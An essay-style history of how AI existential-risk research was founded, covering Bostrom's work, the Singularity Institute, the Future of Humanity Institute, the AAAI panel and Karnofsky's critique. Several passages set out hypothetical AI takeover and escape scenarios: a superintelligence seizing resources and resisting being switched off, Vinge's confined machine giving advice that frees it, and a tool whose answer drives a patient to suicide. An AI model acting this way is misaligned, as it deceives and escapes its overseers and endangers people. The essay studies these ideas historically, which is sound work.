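# How the study of existential risk from advanced AI was founded: primers, networks, workshops and research agendas

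## What it takes to start a research field, and where AI risk stood in 2000

Since about 2000, a small number of philosophers, programmers, scientists and donors have tried to turn a fringe worry, that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, into a subject that researchers study for a living. They wrote introductions for newcomers, founded institutes, held workshops and listed open problems. This work is usually called field-building, which means deliberately creating or enlarging a research field, as distinct from doing the field's research.

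In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This clearly includes extinction, but also a collapse from which civilisation could never recover. It excludes a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

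Existential risk studies is the academic study of all such risks, whether they come from asteroids, nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI. AI existential safety is research that aims to prevent existential risk from AI. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI systems, and many AI safety researchers do not work on extinction at all. Alignment means getting an AI system to act according to the values or intentions of some person, group or humanity as a whole. Alignment alone would not remove the risk, because a system aligned with a tyrant would help the tyrant. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden et al. (2023) note that researchers also worry about people misusing advanced AI.

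The field-builders had four main tools. A primer is a short or popular introduction meant to bring newcomers to the subject. A scholar network links researchers who work on the same subject at different institutions. A workshop brings researchers together for a few days to work on chosen problems. A research agenda lists the problems a field should work on and justifies the choice.

### The argument the founders wanted studied

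In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's passage and added that people could not reliably confine such a machine. What the machine would do depends on its goals, and it could be dangerous without malice. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a superintelligent system to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The example is extreme, but more resources and less interference help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal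 would have reason to take what people need and to resist being switched off.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. He mentioned control only as a proviso and did not mean the paper as a warning. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, was more pessimistic. He thought confining the machine would fail, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free. Vinge thought building in rules would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competitors would build the unrestricted version.

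Vinge wrote in his essay that if the runaway can happen it will, even if every government in the world feared it. That claim alone would leave a research field nothing to do, but he also conceded that people start the process and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". The field's founders tried to influence those conditions. The Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set up with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, said in a statement of its views that if the outcome were already fixed, there would be no sense in trying to change it.

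Critics later attacked every part of the argument, and Burden et al. collect the main objections. Paul Christiano observed that slightly worse versions usually precede a new technology, so a sudden leap to superintelligence would be unusual. Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI might take the form of many limited services rather than one general agent. Ben Garfinkel questioned the inference from "most possible goals are dangerous" to "the goals we build will be dangerous". He noted that most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows have at least one open, but engineers reliably build planes with all of them closed. Burden et al. conclude that the case remains plausible but unproven, and that it never depended on a sudden leap, because gradual progress could also end badly.

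### What makes an intellectual movement succeed

Good's argument was in print for thirty-five years before anyone founded an organisation around it. Sociologists of science would not find the delay strange. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, drew on a range of successful and failed cases to explain when a new research programme gains followers, prestige and a stable place in institutions. By a movement they mean a collective effort to pursue such a programme against resistance from other scholars. They proposed four conditions:

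1. High-status scholars are unhappy with the main direction of thought in their subject. This makes a movement more likely to appear in the first place; the other conditions bear on whether it succeeds.
2. The movement can get hold of resources, above all jobs, research funding and prestige.
3. Its members have places where they meet potential recruits repeatedly, such as laboratories, conferences, retreats and university departments.
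4. Its members frame their ideas so that they fit the existing concerns of the people they want to win over.

The scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons after 1945 met all four. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, recount how veterans of the Manhattan Project in Chicago published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, with support from the president of their university. Two years later the magazine's cover carried the Doomsday Clock, which anyone could understand at a glance. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell signed a manifesto in 1955, and from 1957 the Pugwash conferences let scientists from both sides of the Cold War talk to each other. These people were building a public campaign more than an academic field, and they had an advantage over students of superintelligent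 machines because everybody had already seen the weapon work.

Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog post on the philosophy of social science, argues that Frickel and Gross offer useful generalisations about favourable conditions but say little about how particular institutions and networks brought about particular changes. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Frickel conceded that the theory was still under development as a recipe and that case studies could not by themselves support general conclusions. Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of the Singularity Institute, so at least one of the field-builders had studied the theory while trying to build a field. Frickel also said that scientists are largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive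 science, and that ideas succeed when their supporters organise backing for them.

A movement's success is therefore weak evidence for its claims. Frickel and Gross set out to explain prestige and staying power, and a false doctrine can have both for a while.

### Who gets to count as a scientist

Opponents of a new field often dispute whether the newcomers are doing science at all. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) coined the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to mark some people or claims as outside science. He found that scientists do this to expand into another profession's territory, to keep authority and resources for themselves, and to protect their independence from outside control.

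Gieryn's example of scientists guarding their authority came from early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. Their leading advocate, George Combe, said that anybody could check these claims, and used them to support religious and political reforms. The city's anatomists replied that only specialists could judge, and excluded phrenology from science. According to Gieryn, scientists in such contests typically label their rivals "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur". He did not accuse the scientists of bad faith, and the anatomists were right that skull shape does not reveal character. He argued that scientists draw the line around science differently depending on the rival they face. For example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed useful facts when contrasting science with religion, and pure theory when contrasting it with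 engineering.

AI risk was easy to dismiss in this way. The cosmologist Martin Rees took human extinction seriously, and his book *Our Final Century* (2003) put the odds of civilisation surviving the century at about even. But in the same book, Burden et al. report, he placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and likened belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden et al. find his scepticism reasonable, since nobody had yet given the speculations a formal framework or supported them with observations. The founders also drew a boundary between their work and fiction. The Singularity Institute said it was interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling", and dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction.

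### Signs that a field exists

Frickel and Gross's conditions and Gieryn's disputes suggest six things to look for when judging whether a subject has become a field.

- Shared problems: people who have never met regard the same questions as open, and agree roughly on what would count as progress.
- Posts: employers pay people to work on the subject for longer than a single project.
- Training: a student can learn it from a course, a supervisor or a textbook, without depending on chance reading.
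- Venues: specialists judge one another's work in journals or at regular meetings.
- Money: newcomers can apply for funds, and the subject would survive the loss of any one donor.
- Outside recognition: established scientists in neighbouring subjects cite the work, hire the people or at least argue with them.

A new field may gain posts and recognition at different times. A rich donor can create posts in a year, but recognition depends on other people. Money may even delay it if outsiders come to suspect that researchers reach the conclusions their donors favour.

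### The position in 2000

In 2000, AI existential safety had no university posts, journal or grants, but it did have a long tradition in fiction. In 1863, Samuel Butler wrote about self-improving machines causing human extinction. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, think that an early taste for such stories influenced many scholars who later entered existential risk studies. Fiction is a poor guide to probabilities, though, because writers choose catastrophes that readers will enjoy. Bostrom warned that this "good-story bias" could make people dismiss a dull scenario as far-fetched.

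There was little non-fiction on the subject, and its forecasts had begun to look dated. Good had thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which was now ending. Vinge, who presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium, said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, though he admitted that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The experts he cited disagreed about the hardware. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines, most participants expected machines to match the brain's raw computing power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that the computers of the day fell short by as much as ten orders of magnitude.

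In 2000, the well-known technologist Bill Joy warned of the dangers of several emerging technologies in a *Wired* article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He proposed giving up the most dangerous ones by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This framing had little chance of winning over AI researchers, because Joy was asking them to stop their work without offering them a new problem to work on.

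The history of Bostrom's paper on existential risks shows the kind of venues available. He first gave it as a talk to a special-interest group at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned mainly with nanotechnology. In May 2001 he announced a "presentable version" on an email list and said he would give the paper again at the Transvision conference in Berlin. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, on Foresight's website, he asked for comments and wondered whether the institute might turn the paper into a white paper. The peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published it in March 2002, when he was in the philosophy department at Yale. Beard and Torres now date the start of existential risk studies to this paper.

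Bostrom found it surprising "how little systematic work has been done". He offered three explanations: the gravest risks came from technologies that people had only begun to understand, the subject was unavoidably speculative and crossed many disciplines, and nobody likes to think hard about something so depressing. AI did not yet dominate the subject. When Bostrom listed ways humanity might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability, he put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. He defended including the simulation by arguing that reasons should count for more than untutored intuition, but its presence on the list may well have put off sceptical scientists who were reading about AI risk for the first time.

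### Two ways of dividing the history

Burden et al. divide the history of AI existential safety into three eras, mainly by method. The first was an era of speculation that lasted until about 2000. Reasoning became more formal in the second era, which ended with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others treated an advanced AI as a rational agent maximising some quantity and worked out what might go wrong. Research centres and online communities also appeared in these years. In the third and present era, researchers run experiments on real machine-learning systems and question the older assumptions.

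Beard and Torres cover existential risks of every kind and sort the work mainly by its values and concepts. Their first wave, from 2002, grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and out of a utilitarian wish to fill the future with as much well-being as possible. Few outsiders shared those goals, which they think made the field look absurd to many people and hard to cooperate with. A second wave followed the post-2009 rise of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. A more recent third wave draws on disaster studies and environmental science and concentrates on how the weaknesses of whole societies combine. Beard and Torres stress that the waves are not cohesive groups, that many scholars have moved between them, and that later waves did not replace earlier ones.

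The two accounts also differ over what brought in people and money. Burden et al. point to the publicity around *Superintelligence* and to the success of deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks that took off in 2012. Beard and Torres give most of the credit to effective altruists, who supported the existing institutes and helped to found new ones. Both could be right, since a popular book can bring in money by giving donors a reason to act.

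## 2000–2012: two institutes seek an academic hearing

### The first plan was to build the machine

The Singularity Institute began as an engineering project. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called for a non-profit that would help create an AI more intelligent than any human, which is what he meant by the Singularity. The plan was to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but sets off Good's intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. Yudkowsky, who was about twenty, set 2010 as the target date and said 2005 would be better.

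In 1999 Yudkowsky saw AI mainly as a way to prevent human extinction. He was in a hurry because he considered nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. A superhuman AI might be able to prevent that, so he thought it had to come before nanotechnology. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, which is close to the extinction half of Bostrom's later definition of existential risk.

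He did not think any single team had the resources to write a whole mind. Volunteers would write the core program as open-source software, companies would adopt it because it made programming cheaper, and the resulting industry would improve it. The institute would employ one or two developers at first. He wanted to oppose any attempt to regulate AI and to evade the rules if they passed, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. The institute opened in July 2000 (not in 2005, as Beard and Torres write), and by the following April he had added a note calling much of the plan obsolete. He now thought a small private team might manage without an industry behind it. He had also expected most of the money to come, in the long run, from Silicon Valley millionaires, a forecast that held up well.

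In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky considered how to give a seed AI, which rewrites itself, goals that would survive the rewriting. He used "Friendly AI" to mean advanced AI with reliably benevolent goals. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin complained that this approach treated safety as a matter for programmers alone. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he called the neglect of the political process "a fundamental error". Yudkowsky had explained in the guidelines that he expected any rules Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable" and thought regulation unnecessary anyway.

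Over the next decade the institute moved from programming to theory. Yudkowsky gave up Flare, a programming language he had been creating for the project, because he decided it solved the wrong problem. In 2004 he proposed that a Friendly AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and in 2008 he contributed an introduction to AI risk to an academic volume. The institute kept its original aim. In February 2011 its staff told Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that they were laying the groundwork for building a Friendly AI, which could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team.

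### Oxford

In a 2002 paper, Nick Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four types by how they end. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop further. In a "shriek", some advanced successor to humanity arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilisation gradually loses the things we value. Bostrom concluded that altruists should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster, a rule he called Maxipok.

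In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom explained why the rule should outrank other good causes. He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10¹³ stars and that the region around an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, so 10²³ people could live there in each century. Beard and Torres report that his estimate rises to 10³⁸ if simulated minds count too. With numbers this large, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction seems to outweigh almost any other good deed. The argument depends on the premise that creating happy people is as good as making existing people happy, which many philosophers reject. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian at the time, said that utilitarians favour making people happy but are neutral about creating happy people. One can also want to prevent extinction simply because it would kill everyone alive.

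In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford's philosophy department, where it operated until it closed in 2024. Its most visible early effort to reach other scientists was a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and a book of the same name. Bostrom edited the book with the Serbian astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, and Oxford University Press published it that year. They grouped the risks into those from nature, those from unintended consequences and those from hostile acts. In more than 500 pages, the book covered AI alongside dangers that scientists already studied.

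The arrangement also gave contributors the clear task of tracing the path from a trigger to a catastrophe and finding a place to interrupt it. Beard and Torres think this approach works only when a few simple paths lead to disaster. It suits an asteroid, which astronomers can track and perhaps deflect, better than a famine caused jointly by a war, a bad harvest and a trade ban.

The two institutes worked closely together and divided the work partly by subject and partly by what each kind of organisation could do best. Bostrom said that a university institute could more easily hire postdoctoral researchers and get attention from academics, policymakers and journalists, while the Singularity Institute could take on people with unusual backgrounds and run grass-roots projects. By mid-2012 his own institute had spent nine months concentrating on AI, and he was writing a book on superintelligence.

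### Where the recruits came from

Few people had heard of either institute's subject, so the Singularity Institute spent much of its effort on finding people. Its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, drew about 1,000 attendees, according to the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). The organisers invited well-known speakers such as Ray Kurzweil, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Peter Norvig, co-author of the leading AI textbook. They attracted an audience and press coverage, which made it easier to get speakers the next year. The conference also made a small profit.

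Some of the speakers later wrote about the subject. The most valuable to an institute seeking academic attention was David Chalmers, one of the best-known living philosophers of mind. He published an article arguing that people should take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, and it became the subject of a symposium. It drew more academics than anyone at the Singularity Institute could have brought together with their own paper, and in *The Singularity*, his reply to the symposium, Chalmers thanked the participants for their 26 contributions.

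But speakers at the Summit didn't have to share the institute's views, and the audience could easily come away with a different message. Kurzweil looked forward to the Singularity and seemed to think that openness and strong institutions would make it safe.

LessWrong, a website that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, reached far more people. In 2011 it had over 100,000 unique visitors a month and local groups in more than twenty-five places. AI was only one of its topics. The essays, known as the Sequences, run to more than a million words and deal mostly with how to reason well, on the theory that people who learned to do so would then see the force of the argument about AI. Readers who joined in the technical discussions of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, could become unpaid or part-time associates of the institute, and other readers became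 donors.

Yudkowsky's writing was a slow way to find full-time researchers. In late 2011 a LessWrong member pointed out that several years of it had apparently not produced even one full-time Friendly AI researcher for the institute. Carl Shulman, who worked there, replied that growing numbers of talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing an interest, and that some had started doctorates in AI. He said the institute had no core team or research programme for them to join, partly because Yudkowsky had been busy with the writing that attracted them.

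The third channel was a programme for visiting fellows, who lived and worked with the staff for a few months. Fifteen people came in the summer of 2009. By early 2011 the programme cost about $15,000 a month, mostly for room and board. Only three residents also received a stipend, of $1,500 a month. Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, told Karnofsky that it had almost paid for itself in donations. The fellows were then working on mathematical models of friendliness and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations.

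It is less clear what research the institute got for its money. People who had been there later disagreed even about the programme's purpose. One remembered it as a way of training people for useful roles, including running the institute. Another said the internal scoring system gave fellows points for conference papers and popular posts on LessWrong, but none for improving the organisation. The programme ended in March 2011, and a summer course in rationality replaced it.

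### What half a million dollars a year bought

In the February 2011 interview the institute put its spending at around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey about $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Those four salaries and the fellows' programme came to roughly $400,000. Income over the previous year had been between $500,000 and $700,000. The technology investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of that, between a third and a half, and without his money the institute's income would not have covered its spending.

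When asked whether it could use a lot more funding, the institute said it had no immediate plans for it. Its president wanted money for a project far removed from AI, the "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts that would make sense of confusing research on popular subjects such as nutrition. The project was meant partly to show that the institute's people were good at thinking.

The strategic plan, which came out six months later, was more definite. For 2011–12 the Singularity Institute put public research first because it expected papers to advance its mission and improve its credibility, which would in turn bring in money and better collaborators. Outreach and fundraising came next, then better management, and the Summit last. Yudkowsky was to finish his books on rationality and return to research on Friendly AI. The institute also planned to hand its rationality courses to a new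 organisation.

With no increase in donations, the institute expected to enlarge the Summit, rebuild its website and add four to eight research associates. A second list depended on raising a further $500,000 a year:

- two more full-time researchers
- a two-week summer programme for students who had done very well in mathematics or computing competitions
- large cash prizes for solving important problems
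- places for tenured professors who wanted to spend a sabbatical at the institute
- workshops or seminars on AI, perhaps together with the Future of Humanity Institute.

Nearly everything on the second list would have put the institute's ideas in front of trained outsiders, who could have found the mistakes in them. The activities on the first list were cheaper but mostly reached people who already liked the institute. A visiting professor would have done more for the institute's academic standing than a new website, and workshops later became central to its work.

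The prizes had a different problem, because offering one for "Friendly AI" would have been pointless while nobody could say what a correct answer looked like. A reader of the plan pointed out that mathematicians respond more to a well-posed problem than to cash, so the institute should first define its problems precisely. Luke Muehlhauser, a newcomer who had started as an intern in April 2011, agreed and said he was already working on it.

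### The AI researchers look into it

Professional AI researchers had considered the matter two years earlier. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell, but nobody from either institute. They talked by email and telephone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The organisers chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA.

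*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The relevant subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to shorter-term problems such as privacy, malicious software and legal liability. The panel's chairs attributed the radical views to "futurists and science-fiction authors". This resembles a polite form of the boundary work that Gieryn described.

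The panel's reasons are hard to find, because the chairs published only an interim report of a few pages, which gives the conclusion with very little argument. They mentioned that AI scientists found their field's progress somewhat disappointing, in contrast to the biologists of 1975, who had just learned to modify genes and had stopped some experiments while they thought about the dangers. Slow progress is a good reason not to hurry, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous if somebody built one. A LessWrong member who later came across the report complained of finding nothing from the panel that justified its position.

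Though sceptical, the panel's members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different versions were. This was close to what the institutes were asking for. In 2012, Springer published a collection on the singularity that reprinted the panel's report, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). The same book included *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a chapter from the Singularity Institute arguing that human values are too complex to specify easily.

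In a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see. Technical progress had persuaded researchers whom the institutes' arguments had not. Horvitz also continued the panel's work. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes how he persuaded Stanford University to host a century-long programme with a new report every five years. His list of topics included loss of control, and he wanted research into the feared outcomes even if it only showed them to be impossible. He still expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would do more harm.

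### GiveWell asks for evidence

Karnofsky was a more persistent outside judge. He had co-founded GiveWell to find charities that do the most good per dollar, and he later led Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk. At first he was sympathetic. In a June 2010 blog post (GiveWell, 2010), he wrote that the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, and he planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

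In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky accepted that unfriendly AI was an existential risk but had doubts about this particular group. He said that the people best placed to judge its arguments mostly ignored them, and that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few endorsed the group's mission. In reply, the staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal, had found no one, and had become a donor. Karnofsky had not known about Tallinn and said that talking to him might change his mind.

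He also saw no impressive achievements, such as patents, successful products or important publications outside philosophy. If the staff really had rare insight, he thought, they should be able to turn it into something outsiders could recognise. They replied that they were trying to publish in academic journals, but acknowledged that frequent changes of direction had left them with little to show so far.

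Karnofsky and the staff disagreed about commercial products. Karnofsky thought that a group with unique insight into AI should be able to sell a harmless application, such as speech recognition or translation, and that the market would then test its abilities. The staff answered that publishing knowledge of general use in building AI could help somebody else build an unfriendly one first. Both had a point. A safety organisation may defeat its own purpose if it speeds up the technology, but outsiders cannot judge its best work if it keeps that work secret.

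Some supporters argued that the stakes were so high that even an infinitesimal chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky called this a case of "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money from you by promising an absurdly large reward that you cannot quite rule out. The staff agreed with him on this point and said that they did not use the argument.

Karnofsky spoke to Tallinn that May, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) together prepared an edited version of the exchange, in which Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted the comparison because, he said, there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what everyone imagined, and the actions people associated with defusing it might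 set it off.

The most productive part came afterwards, by email. Karnofsky asked why an advanced AI had to act at all. It could work like Google Maps, which proposes a route and leaves the driving to you. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he had not considered, and a day later he divided it into three cases. If the program was too weak to foresee the effects of changing its own code, it would not be very dangerous. If it was strong enough and made the changes, the result would be the familiar intelligence explosion. If it was strong enough but did not make them, anyone could connect it to a simple second program that repeatedly requested the best next step and carried it out. Karnofsky agreed that such a tool would be enormously dangerous, but mainly because a person might use it to seize power, which he thought research on Friendly AI would do little to prevent. Tallinn conceded that the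 research would not help much at that stage, but thought it could help earlier by making it more likely that someone built a Friendly AI first.

### The critique of 2012

A year later, in May 2012, Karnofsky published a much longer assessment on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute and why he now believed donors would serve its mission better by withholding their money. Muehlhauser, who had become executive director the previous November, read the draft and said he generally agreed. He wrote that the complaints were either correct, or incorrect in ways the institute had never clearly explained in writing.

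The first of Karnofsky's three objections to the institute's case was that a "Friendly" AI would itself be extremely dangerous. Even with a formal proof of safety checked by 100 of the world's best-qualified people, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the machine on and let it reshape the world. The proof might contain an error or define safety wrongly, or the machine might have a faulty picture of the world. He also argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and this one allowed no test. Muehlhauser replied that the institute had been saying for years how hard the problem was, that not trying would be worse, and that the objection had force only if there was a safer alternative.

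Karnofsky's second objection relied on a distinction between two kinds of program, agents and tools, which he had developed from the Google Maps idea. Both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays the result, with its reasoning and the likely consequences, for a person to use or ignore. Since programmers can usually separate the two steps, he expected advanced AI to come as a tool by default, and he thought such a tool could help people study safety. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on the subject.

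Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, gave four answers:

1. Building a safe tool takes much the same knowledge as building a safe agent, because both need an accurate model of the world and of the user. The institute's work would therefore not go to waste.
2. "Just show me the plan" is safe only in English. Somebody has to write down mathematically what counts as a good explanation, and a powerful program may satisfy the formula in a horrible way. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain, correctly predicting that the patient will despair and commit suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost.
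3. Hardly anyone else had thought the tool an obvious solution. Norvig's textbook gave three and a half pages to Friendly AI and the risks of AI and did not mention it. Plenty of ordinary software also acts without asking, from a car's stability control to programs that trade shares in microseconds.
4. Choosing between such designs is a job for full-time specialists, which was the institute's reason for existing.

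The third answer excuses the institute's silence but does not show that tools are unsafe. The second is the strongest, though it assumes that the program selects its explanations for their effect on the reader, while Karnofsky's tool was supposed only to report a calculation. Later events gave some support to both men. The leading AI systems came from training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and nobody wrote an explicit list of goals into them, which fits Karnofsky's doubts. But companies soon had them acting as agents because having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, the same reason Yudkowsky had given for expecting software to act on its own.

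Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's whole view depended on a sudden jump to superhuman AI. If less general tools came first, they might change the world so much that theories from 2012 became useless. Programmers might also find that making a system intelligent and making it helpful were in practice the same job. He put the chance at over 90% that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless. Muehlhauser answered that the case required fewer assumptions than critics supposed, and that the institute existed to reduce the risk by whatever method looked best, with building a Friendly AI only one option. Karnofsky accepted that this broader mission weakened some of his criticisms, but said it raised the standard for the organisation. He argued that donors can judge a group with one narrow task by its results, but must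 trust the general competence of a group that may do anything that seems useful. He did not have that trust in the institute.

The second half of the critique was about that competence. Karnofsky mentioned, among other things, the theft of $118,803 from an organisation with a yearly budget of $541,080. He dated the theft to 2009, while Muehlhauser dated it to 2010. Muehlhauser answered in a comment under Karnofsky's post with a long list of improvements since September 2011. The table lists the main complaints, the institute's replies, and the changes it had made or planned by summer 2012.

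| Karnofsky's complaint | The institute's reply | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Its arguments are vague | Muehlhauser agreed that they often were | A plain-language introduction, a bibliography and a list of open research problems |
| Few impressive people endorse its specific views | In 2011 staff had named Thiel and Tallinn | Muehlhauser listed no new endorsements |
| It avoids tests of its own ability | It was seeking journal publication, but feared that selling AI products would be dangerous | More peer-reviewed papers due in 2012 than in all earlier years together; no products |
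| Staff think themselves unusually rational without proof | Rationality predicts success only weakly | No new test of the belief |
| Much of its activity has little to do with AI | Outreach brings in people and money | A separate organisation to take over the rationality courses |
| It failed to prevent a large theft | It had won court judgments for much of the money | Fewer bank accounts, with three or four people checking them |

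The institute conceded almost all the criticism of its management and was trying to address the complaints about publishing and clarity. It held its position on commercial products and tool AI.

Most of these changes came before the critique, so it cannot have caused them. The public interview of February 2011 may have helped. One donor who had found it disappointing gave another $500 when the strategic plan appeared, pleased that the institute was responding to criticism. Muehlhauser's own explanation was that a donor database, proper accounts and a strategic plan all came straight out of a beginner's handbook on running a non-profit. He wrote that when he telephoned the institute's advisers for help, most of them said nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Many of the changes had cost very little. Yudkowsky answered that he had known he could not run the organisation himself,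 and that donors had kept it alive until it found someone who could.

Karnofsky said he had a generally positive impression of the new leadership and would not be surprised by further improvement. But he did not think a group was entitled to support just because it was the only one working on a problem. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money into a fund for that purpose and wait for better organisations.

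## 2008–2016: introductions written for newcomers

Anyone who wanted to check the Singularity Institute's arguments, as Karnofsky did, had to piece them together from essays, emails and conversations. Between 2008 and 2015, people at the two institutes and one popular blogger wrote at least seven introductions that could save newcomers this work.

### Seven places to start

Yudkowsky wrote the earliest introduction, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), for the book on catastrophic risks that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. He sent a draft to eight email lists in June 2006. In the covering message, *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) called it "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to link to it instead of his 2001 guidelines. In a draft from that August, Yudkowsky (2006) explained that he had cited no major works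 on the subject because, as far as he could tell, none existed.

Yudkowsky spent much of the chapter on why people misjudge AI. One reason he gave is that they imagine a human mind inside the machine. He described an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, who told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they still pictured Uncomp in strongly human terms. He also thought people underrate intelligence because the word reminds them of the gap between Einstein and a village idiot, when they should think of the gap between humans and mice.

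Yudkowsky (2008) compared two kinds of strategy. He argued that raising a hundred million dollars for a concentrated technical effort would be hard, but vastly easier than winning over most of the world, which would take more than one person's whole life. He let anyone copy the chapter from his website as long as they left the text unaltered, and the institute's site has a Korean translation.

When Muehlhauser put Yudkowsky's introduction at the top of a reading list, one LessWrong reader advised him to begin with Chalmers's article instead, because Yudkowsky took so long to get to the point. The institute also had a shorter text, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, which went straight to Good's intelligence explosion. Three visiting fellows helped write it.

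Muehlhauser wrote for several audiences. He and Salamon wrote *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) for academics. It reviews the evidence for three claims: that there is a good chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI may well follow, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. Yudkowsky recommended it as a compact overview for people waiting for Bostrom's book.

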